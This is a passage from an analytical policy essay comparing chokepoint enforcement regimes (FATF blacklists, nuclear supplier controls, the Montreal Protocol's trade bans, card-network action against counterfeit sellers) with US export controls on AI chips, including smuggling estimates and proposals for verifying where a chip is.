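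Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks penalize the countries that the FATF lists. Foreign banks see a listed country as a riskier place to do business and move money elsewhere, which gives its government a reason to change its laws even though no other state has punished it. Morse finds that listing led banks to move resources away and significantly increased the number of states with laws that make financing terrorism a crime.

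A simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries couldn't establish this. The FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, so listed countries have more laws left to pass. They may also be poorer or less stable, which could scare banks away even without a list. Morse uses duration models, which estimate whether a country that still lacks the law becomes more likely to pass it once it is listed. She also uses matching, which compares listed countries with unlisted ones that resemble them in measurable ways. These methods address only differences that a researcher can measure, so they can't rule out that, for instance, the United States was privately pressing the same governments that the FATF listed.

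Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that banks are the reason. Using a more complete record of listings, they find no statistically significant link between being listed and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Their analysis follows countries over time and allows for lasting differences between them and for changes that affect every country in the same year. They suggest that banks might not react because a warning about a whole country adds little to what they already know. Banks have to consult dozens or even hundreds of other lists, and they buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients from specialist firms.

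On this view, governments comply because they believe that listing will hurt, and nobody checks whether it does. But the threat could be real even without a measurable loss, because the countries with the most to lose may pass the law before the FATF lists them, or so soon afterwards that banks never leave. The data would then show little damage, much as with the imposed sanctions in the numerical example.

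Binding law also played a part. Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all member states to make financing terrorism a crime. Every country in Morse's study therefore already had a duty to pass the law she uses as her main outcome. Many didn't pass it until later, so the obligation alone was evidently not enough. But her study can't show that listing would have worked without the obligation. It is better evidence that pressure outside a treaty can help enforce a duty states already have.

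### How far the blacklist carries over to AI

The FATF's demands are easy to meet, at least on paper. A government can pass a law against terrorist financing and then do little to make its banks apply it, and many do. Similarly, a government could require AI safety reviews by law but exempt its own laboratory. Morse's results support the hope that market pressure can spread such laws, but they offer little evidence about whether it could stop a training run.

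A training run may also be worth far more to a government than a weak banking law. In the earlier model of compliance, suppose the threat of losing access is worth 8. That is enough to sway a government that gains 2 by keeping its weak banking law, but not one that gains 10 from a training run. The countries the FATF has listed have mostly been developing ones that need foreign capital. It has never listed the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

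In some respects, chips should work better than bank accounts as a chokepoint. The FATF depends on thousands of banks that each decide for themselves how to interpret and act on its lists, while a handful of companies can stop the supply of advanced chips, and their governments can order them to. But the FATF eases the assurance problem by telling a listed country what it must fix and removing it from the list once it has done so.

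If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right that the FATF relies largely on belief, chips also differ in how quickly a government can test the threat. A finance minister can't easily tell whether investment fell because of a blacklist or a bad harvest, so belief in the blacklist's power can last for years without much evidence. A government that defies a chip supplier will find out fairly soon whether it can still get chips.

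## Earlier cases: nuclear technology, the ozone treaty and card payments

Governments and companies enforced rules through bottlenecks long before AI chips existed. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons combine a treaty with control of supplies. The members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, created their own bottleneck by refusing to trade with non-members. Card networks have cut off sellers of counterfeit goods without a treaty. The five questions for any measure are whether it reaches the violator, spares others, changes conduct, lasts, and enforces an agreed rule. Each case does well on some and badly on others.

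### The nuclear treaty, its inspectors and the suppliers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has different rules for two groups of states. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had all tested a nuclear device before 1967. They may keep their weapons but must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

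Members without nuclear weapons must also let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. Its inspectors compare a state's records with what they find at its reactors and plants. For two decades they looked mainly at sites the state had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a large secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information, but each state can choose whether to sign it. If the agency finds a breach, it can report the state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

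The treaty also limits supply. Members may export nuclear material and specially designed equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA inspection. In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which lists sensitive goods and sets conditions for selling them. In 1992 its members added dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, and agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to buyers that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. The group's guidelines are not a treaty, and each of the 48 member governments applies them through its own export law.

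A state that wants to buy a reactor therefore knows what it has to do, which eases the assurance problem. But the suppliers can change the terms. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from the full-inspection requirement. India had stayed outside the NPT and tested nuclear weapons, but it gained access to the trade that other states had earned by giving up such weapons.

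### Pakistan and the limits of supply controls

Pakistan never joined the NPT either, so its weapons programme did not violate the treaty. It began the programme in 1972, after losing a war with India. A few years later Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left his job with a Dutch contractor and took designs for gas centrifuges to Pakistan, along with the names of companies that made the parts. Centrifuges enrich uranium, which can then fuel a reactor or a bomb. Pakistan bought many components from European firms, often ones that no control list covered. When governments extended the lists, Pakistan found other suppliers or made the parts itself.

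Controls did close off one route when France, under American pressure, backed out of selling Pakistan a plant that could have produced plutonium. But by the mid-1980s Pakistan could probably enrich enough uranium for a weapon, and it tested several in 1998. Khan's network had meanwhile begun selling centrifuge technology to other countries, including Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls failed to stop Pakistan and left the suppliers with a new competitor that ignored their rules.

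State coercion was no more effective. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, but resumed it in 1981 because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It stopped the aid again in 1990, after those forces had left.

Pakistan worked from stolen designs, but Kemp (2014), a former adviser on nonproliferation at the US State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that states don't need them. After studying the history of centrifuges in twenty countries, he concludes that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. Declassified American and British government studies support this view. Kemp also thinks that a hidden centrifuge programme is extremely hard to detect.

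According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, and that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News reports his finding that existing nonproliferation policies would not have prevented past centrifuge programmes.

Most countries that can build centrifuges have no nuclear weapons. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, for example, all enrich uranium under inspection. This suggests that what a government wants matters more than what it can buy, and Kemp thinks policy should focus on reducing the demand for weapons. Jenkins points out in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American nuclear experts have argued over supply and demand since 1945. Kemp's history is strong evidence that supply controls cannot stop a capable and determined state, but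 weaker evidence that they have no effect, because it covers countries that worked on centrifuges and can't show how many others would have tried if suppliers had sold the equipment freely.

### What delay is worth

Defenders of supply controls reply that a delay can be enough if diplomats use it. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Libya spent years buying centrifuge parts from Khan's network, never got a working plant, and gave up its programme in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States. Libya had plenty of money but few engineers, so the phrase "nearly all states" may be too strong. Iran began work on centrifuges in the 1980s and still had no weapon when it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

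South Korea is probably the best example of supply controls and diplomacy working together. In the 1970s it planned to buy a French plant that could have given it plutonium for weapons. The United States persuaded it to cancel the purchase by putting their alliance at risk. South Korea depended on American troops for its defence, so the United States could withhold much more than nuclear equipment.

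Argentina and Brazil fit Kemp's argument better. Both learned to enrich uranium themselves in the 1980s, despite the suppliers' controls. They stopped short of building weapons because their civilian governments ended their rivalry, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

Delay did little good in Pakistan's case, because the United States put other priorities first for most of the 1980s and nobody settled Pakistan's conflict with India. A government that defends a control as a means of delay should therefore be able to say how it will use the extra time.

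The United States sometimes also applied nuclear controls to computers. According to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, the Reagan administration debated for years whether to let India buy an American supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray, and India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

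Nextgov quotes Kemp as writing that "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static" while states' own abilities have grown. A centrifuge from the 1960s can still enrich uranium for a bomb, so once a state learns to build one, controls on the supply of centrifuges permanently stop working against it. By contrast, a chipmaker that catches up with today's best chips will be behind again in a few years if the leaders keep improving. Supply controls may therefore work longer against a state that wants to match the best AI models. But if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, the problem is much closer to the nuclear one.

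Nuclear controls interfere relatively little with peaceful users, because inspection lets trade in reactors and fuel continue. But they cut India's civilian power stations off from most foreign suppliers for over thirty years, and India still kept its nuclear weapons.

### How the ozone treaty made a bottleneck

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. They also destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required richer members to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. At later meetings, members tightened this to a complete phase-out by the end of 1995. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to meet their targets.

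The Montreal Protocol's members created a chokepoint by agreeing to stop trading CFCs with non-members, although no company or country controlled the supply of CFCs as ASML controls that of EUV machines. Hathaway and Shapiro count this refusal to trade as outcasting. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how far the restrictions went.

| Trade with non-members | What the treaty's members did |
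|---|---|
| Buying the main CFCs and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers | Banned it from 1990 |
| Selling them | Banned it from 1993 |
| Buying products that contain them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners | Agreed a list that took effect in 1992, with bans due within a year |
| Buying products made with them, such as electronics | Considered a ban, but dropped the idea in 1993 because checking would cost too much |

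The ban on sales had a large gap at first. The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's article on trade with non-members, stopped only developing members from exporting to non-members. The members extended the ban to all members in later amendments. They also exempted any non-member that could show it was meeting the treaty's limits, so a state could keep its trade without joining.

The pressure increased as membership grew, because each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer trading partners. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and only 24 states, with a total of about 120 million people, had not joined. Ratification became universal in 2009, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

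### Why almost every state joined

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade ban mattered. Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and the OECD thought it could probably have become self-sufficient, so a ban on selling it CFCs would soon have had little effect. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and its factories used CFCs. The treaty put its access to American and European markets at risk, and it joined in 1992. The threat worked on South Korea, although the members decided a year later that a ban on electronics made with CFCs was impractical and never imposed one.

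Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined the ozone treaty before 1990, even though it had included trade restrictions from the start. India and China said they would join only if they received enough money to adapt. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. They set aside $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million for India and China. Funding up to 1999 totalled about $1.3 billion. Membership rose quickly after the 1990 agreement, though the trade restrictions may also have contributed, since they had only just begun to take effect that year.

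Good substitutes also made the treaty easier to accept. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could bring alternatives to market within about five years. Some American companies were already patenting new chemicals and stood to gain from a worldwide switch, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. Other solutions needed no new chemicals. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, which saved it more than $300,000 a year.

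The ozone treaty itself probably brought about some of the substitutes for CFCs. Even in the more cautious estimates by Dugoua (2021), the treaty increased patents on CFC alternatives by about 135% and scientific articles on them by about 180%. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, are more sceptical about the treaty's early effect. They find that countries' cuts in the late 1980s are consistent with each country acting in its own interest, and that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explain most of the variation in those cuts. If countries were acting in their own interest, the first cuts were partly the easy cooperation that Downs and colleagues warned about. But the evidence comes from before the trade ban began, so it can't show whether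 the ban later persuaded reluctant states to join.

The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the ban, the fund and the other incentives, but the history suggests that different incentives worked on different states. Money seems to have been decisive for India and China, and market access for South Korea, while substitutes made compliance cheaper for everyone.

Substitutes helped the ozone treaty because they replaced the product it was phasing out, which gave states less reason to break the rule. Substitutes for Nvidia's chips would weaken a chip control, because a state could use them to carry on with the forbidden training. An AI treaty would benefit as the ozone treaty did only if developers had a safer way, at a similar cost, to get what they want from the most powerful models.

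The ozone bottleneck also didn't have to last long, because most factories had no reason to go back once they had switched to other chemicals.

### When members broke the ozone rules

The trade ban targets countries outside the treaty, and the members have treated violators among themselves more gently. After Russia missed its targets in 1996, the members recommended international aid to help it phase out the chemicals and noted that it had restricted its exports. In 1997 they required licences for all trade in the controlled substances, but rejected a proposal to stop trading with members that failed to introduce them.

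The treaty's parties adopted the licences because of smuggling. By the late 1990s the illegal trade came to an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still wanted CFCs, and traders could pass off newly made chemicals as recycled ones, which the treaty did not restrict. Developing countries could also still produce CFCs legally, so customs officers had to tell legal shipments from illegal ones.

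The most serious known violation of the ozone treaty became public in 2018. Production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010, but atmospheric scientists noticed that its concentration was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by roughly a quarter after 2012, probably because someone in East Asia was making the gas again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11.

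In 2019 Rigby, Park and colleagues (cited in Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman) traced at least 40 to 60% of the global rise to eastern China. They worked out from wind patterns where the air sampled at stations in South Korea and Japan had come from. They could not say where the rest of the increase came from.

Other members questioned China at the treaty's meetings and asked it to improve its monitoring. China inspected foam companies, destroyed illegal production equipment and tightened its controls. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back almost to their earlier level, without anyone imposing a trade ban. The Chinese government had little to lose by cooperating, because the violators were small private companies trying to save money on foam. A government that had ordered the production might have behaved very differently.

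This success also depended on the gas spreading through the atmosphere, where other countries can measure it without permission. Even so, the violation went on for about five years before anyone reported it. A training run releases nothing comparable, and the one in the earlier example would take 97 days.

### How researchers traced spam to a few banks

Card payments show what a bottleneck can achieve without a treaty. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues investigated which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the sites that sold medicines, counterfeit software and imitation luxury goods. Most of these sites belonged to affiliate programmes, which run the shop, take the payment and deliver the goods, while independent spammers bring in customers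 for a commission.

The researchers then attempted 120 purchases. The bank that had issued their cards told them which bank had handled the seller's side of each payment. The 76 authorised purchases went through only 13 banks, and three of these served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. The 95% figure is a share of spam, not sales, and assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which was nearly always true of the test purchases.

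Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but a spammer could replace an address for less than a dollar. Arranging a new way to take card payments took at least five days and often weeks. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study. The banks were the better target because sellers had few alternatives and finding one was slow.

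### What happened when the banks withdrew

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea when companies began to act on it. A company whose goods were being counterfeited would place a test order and complain to the card network, usually Visa. The network identified the seller's bank and told it to fix the problem or face fines. A seller that lost its account could also lose the money the bank had held back to cover refunds, often more than $1 million.

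The researchers placed 429 successful orders with 40 programmes over two years and obtained records of about 170 complaints. The seller's account nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table below shows what happened to the researchers' next orders from a programme after one of its accounts became inactive.

| Next order | Software, no complaint (44 accounts) | Software, complaint (16) | Medicines, no complaint (141) | Medicines, complaint (32) |
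|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Went through a different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks but did not usually put them out of business, at least not at once. Sellers of medicines were no more likely to stop after a complaint than without one. The result for software looks stronger, but 38% is only six accounts out of 16. Some programmes had also learned to recognise and refuse test orders, so a failed order did not always mean a seller had lost its bank. A Latvian bank that several software sellers used also collapsed for unrelated reasons just as the complaints began.

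The sellers' own statements are better evidence that the software campaign worked. One programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new way to take payments, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, reported that 90% of them had shut down. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of the software company behind the campaign, which targeted every programme and then each new account, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. The complaints about medicines were less thorough, and that business was larger and more profitable.

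Customers mattered as much as banks, because sellers could adopt a new payment system within days but couldn't make ordinary shoppers use it. Some sellers tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards, without success. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found the same pattern in the leaked records of a service that attacked websites for money. When the service lost access to PayPal, customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

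The surviving sellers adapted in other ways. Some demanded a copy of the customer's identity card to keep out investigators, although one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders then went through. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products but kept counterfeiting other companies'. Many pharmacies disguised their transactions as sales of cosmetics or groceries, and the share of mislabelled payments rose from about 10% to almost 70%. A few years later, McCoy (2016) described specialised middlemen who sold counterfeiters card processing designed to survive complaints. The campaign therefore needed constant effort to keep working.

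But it spared most honest businesses, because each complaint named a particular seller and followed a test purchase. The rule was also fairly clear. Banks had accepted the card networks' ban on counterfeit goods as a condition of membership, and the sales infringed trademarks in the customers' countries. But as Levchenko and colleagues noted, the sales were not necessarily illegal in the banks' own countries.

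### Whether states resemble merchants

A counterfeiter sells for money, so it will close once getting paid costs more than the sales bring in. A government may want a powerful AI model for its security and accept heavy losses to get one. Unlike an online pharmacy, it can also subsidise a replacement for years, order its own banks and citizens to use it, or retaliate against the gatekeeper's country.

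After Visa and Mastercard cut off several Russian banks in 2014, the Russian government set up a national system for processing domestic card payments. When both networks suspended their Russian business in 2022, cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops. A domestic payment system wouldn't have helped the counterfeiters, because most of their customers were in Western countries.

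The payment studies are therefore better evidence about companies than about states. They suggest that cutting off access could work well against a private AI developer that rents its chips and sells to foreign customers, unless a government supplies it.

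## What chip export controls have achieved

The American controls on AI chips test how well a chokepoint works against a state that can pay for substitutes and retaliate. Since October 2022, anyone sending the fastest AI chips to China has needed a US government licence, even for chips made in Taiwan.

### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. It scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. Any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence to go to China.

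Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and a shipment from Taiwan to China would normally be outside American law. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to a foreign-made chip if certain American technology or software went directly into making it, or if it came from a factory whose essential equipment derives from such technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses machines from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the rule covers nearly all advanced AI chips. It also bars TSMC from making such chips for Chinese designers. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of access to American machines and software.

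A ban on selling chips to China would soon stop working if China could buy the machines to make its own. The United States can't easily prevent that alone, because ASML is Dutch and several other important toolmakers are Japanese. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China because the Dutch government has withheld the licence. In 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Each government acts under its own export law, and no treaty obliges it to continue. The American think tank IFP argues that these machine controls are the reason Huawei can't make AI chips in large numbers.

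### Four years of changing rules

The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened them.

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, and for many chipmaking machines |
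| October 2023 | Dropped the condition about links, and added some 40 countries from which chips might reach China |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case |

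Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with each round of export controls. In response to the 2022 rule, it slowed the links between chips but kept the chips' processing speed. After BIS closed that loophole, Nvidia sold China the H20, which has a total processing performance of only about 2,400 but runs trained models well because its memory is fast. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips together had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the H20.

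The AI Diffusion Rule would have been the broadest chip export control. It would have let eighteen close allies buy chips almost freely and barred sales to China, Russia and about twenty other states under American arms embargoes. Most other countries would have faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100-class chips each through 2027, although companies that met American security standards could have bought more. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that one aim was to concentrate the training of large models in the United States and among trusted partners. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, so there is no evidence on whether it would have worked.

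Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for the H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe the conditions that a seller must now meet:

- The sales must not delay American orders.
- Total shipments to China must not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users.
- The seller must identify the final users, including anyone with remote access.
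- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which allows the government to charge a 25% tariff.

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 performs as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Actual sales may be much lower, because the Chinese government approves imports selectively and has reportedly made some buyers purchase domestic chips too. BIS tightened the controls again in November 2026, mainly to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries.

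### How many chips get through

Estimates of chip smuggling have grown quickly. For 2023, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips. For 2024, CNAS (2025) estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that estimate through 2025. Epoch AI then made its own estimate and compared all three in H100-equivalents.

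| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways. First, it added up the publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled the result up to account for unnoticed cases. This gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gave a median of 700,000.

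The estimate based on alleged cases depends heavily on how much diversion investigators and journalists notice. Assuming 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 if they noticed 80% of diversion, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible and uses 25% as its central value, partly because of evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, although chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than tax evaders.

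The three estimates broadly agree, but they aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took parts of its grey-market calculation from CNAS. Epoch AI also averaged the results of its two methods, which narrows the final range. The narrower range is reasonable if the methods' errors are unrelated, but both methods rely on investigative reporting and may share its gaps.

Trade statistics provide evidence about smuggling that doesn't rely on journalists or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest court case. However, two countries' trade records can disagree for innocent reasons,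 such as classifying goods differently, and the comparison covers only one route.

Court cases offer firmer evidence, but about much smaller quantities. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors believe that most of the servers reached China, but the indictment explicitly claims this for $510 million worth. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers only 1,776 H100s. Courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI published its list in April 2026.

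The Supermicro case and that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, make up nearly nine-tenths of that list. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the missing chips never went to China, the list shrinks by more than a third. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies in November 2026.

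Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public admission of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections gave the impression that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to see some of its equipment. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

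Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying it. It doesn't show whether the number of smuggled chips is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the inquiry is continuing and that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

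### China's share of the world's compute

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). By number of chips, China's share was about 18%, so the average AI chip in China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect from a control based on speed.

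Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, or 3% of the world's. This implies that China held roughly 9% of world compute and would have held about 6% without smuggling. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's compute, but China's share of the world total would still be only about 13%. Smugglers therefore get many chips past the controls, but not enough to bring China's compute close to that of the United States.

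It's harder to say how much of this difference the controls caused. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-centre sales. If China had kept that share of all AI compute, it would have roughly twice what it has now. But American companies have also spent heavily on data centres, which would have reduced China's share anyway. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy whose other half is building up compute in the United States and partner countries. China's own import limits have also kept some chips out.

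Counts of Chinese compute probably miss some of it, too. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little. Customs records don't show which chips Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also points out that H100-equivalents measure only peak speed, although memory and software also affect what a chip can do.

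Using scenarios, Rhodium Group estimated that the United States would have about 6 times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027 without stricter enforcement, and 12 times as much if it stopped smuggling, restricted remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. By 2030, the ratio under strict enforcement could range from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how many chips China makes. The scenarios tighten all three measures together, so they don't show what ending smuggling alone would achieve.

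### Why the gap between models is a poor measure

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than these compute figures might suggest. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in models.

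The gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show whether the controls have failed, because it doesn't measure how good Chinese models would have been without them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* suggests that developers such as DeepSeek can adapt to a shortage of compute. But if Chinese developers had been able to buy any chip they wanted, their models might have been level with American ones or even ahead of them, though they might also still have been three months behind.

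A rough calculation shows that compute is only part of the explanation. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assumed, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's models about two years later if nothing else differed, whereas Raschka puts the lag at three months.

One likely reason is that a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much goes into any single training run. American compute is split among several rival developers, which also use much of it to serve customers. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from American models already on the market. They also have smuggled chips, rented chips and chips they bought before the rules tightened.

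A comparison of the best released models also leaves out some effects of a chip shortage. A shortage may limit how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run at once, even if it still produces one excellent model. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter controls, cites DeepSeek's chief executive as admitting that the controls remain the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress. That suggests the controls do slow Chinese companies, although a chief executive may also find them a convenient excuse. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the best systems on each side could be wider than three months.

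### Checking where a chip is

Diversion estimates are so wide partly because nobody routinely checks where a chip is after it leaves the factory. A location check would measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light moves about a third more slowly through optical fibre, so if the whole route is fibre, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres.

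Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that a chip is close to the server. A slow reply proves very little, since slow equipment or indirect cables may have caused the delay. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China, and an honest owner with an ordinary connection might fail that test.

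Early prototypes can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran. The experts they consulted saw location checks mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate first. The method works only if nobody can copy the chip's secret key, and it doesn't reveal who is using the chip remotely.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of check on exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms might take about four years. The department could choose among methods including location signals, periodic inspections and statements by the companies themselves, so it could carry out the law without requiring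 location signals.

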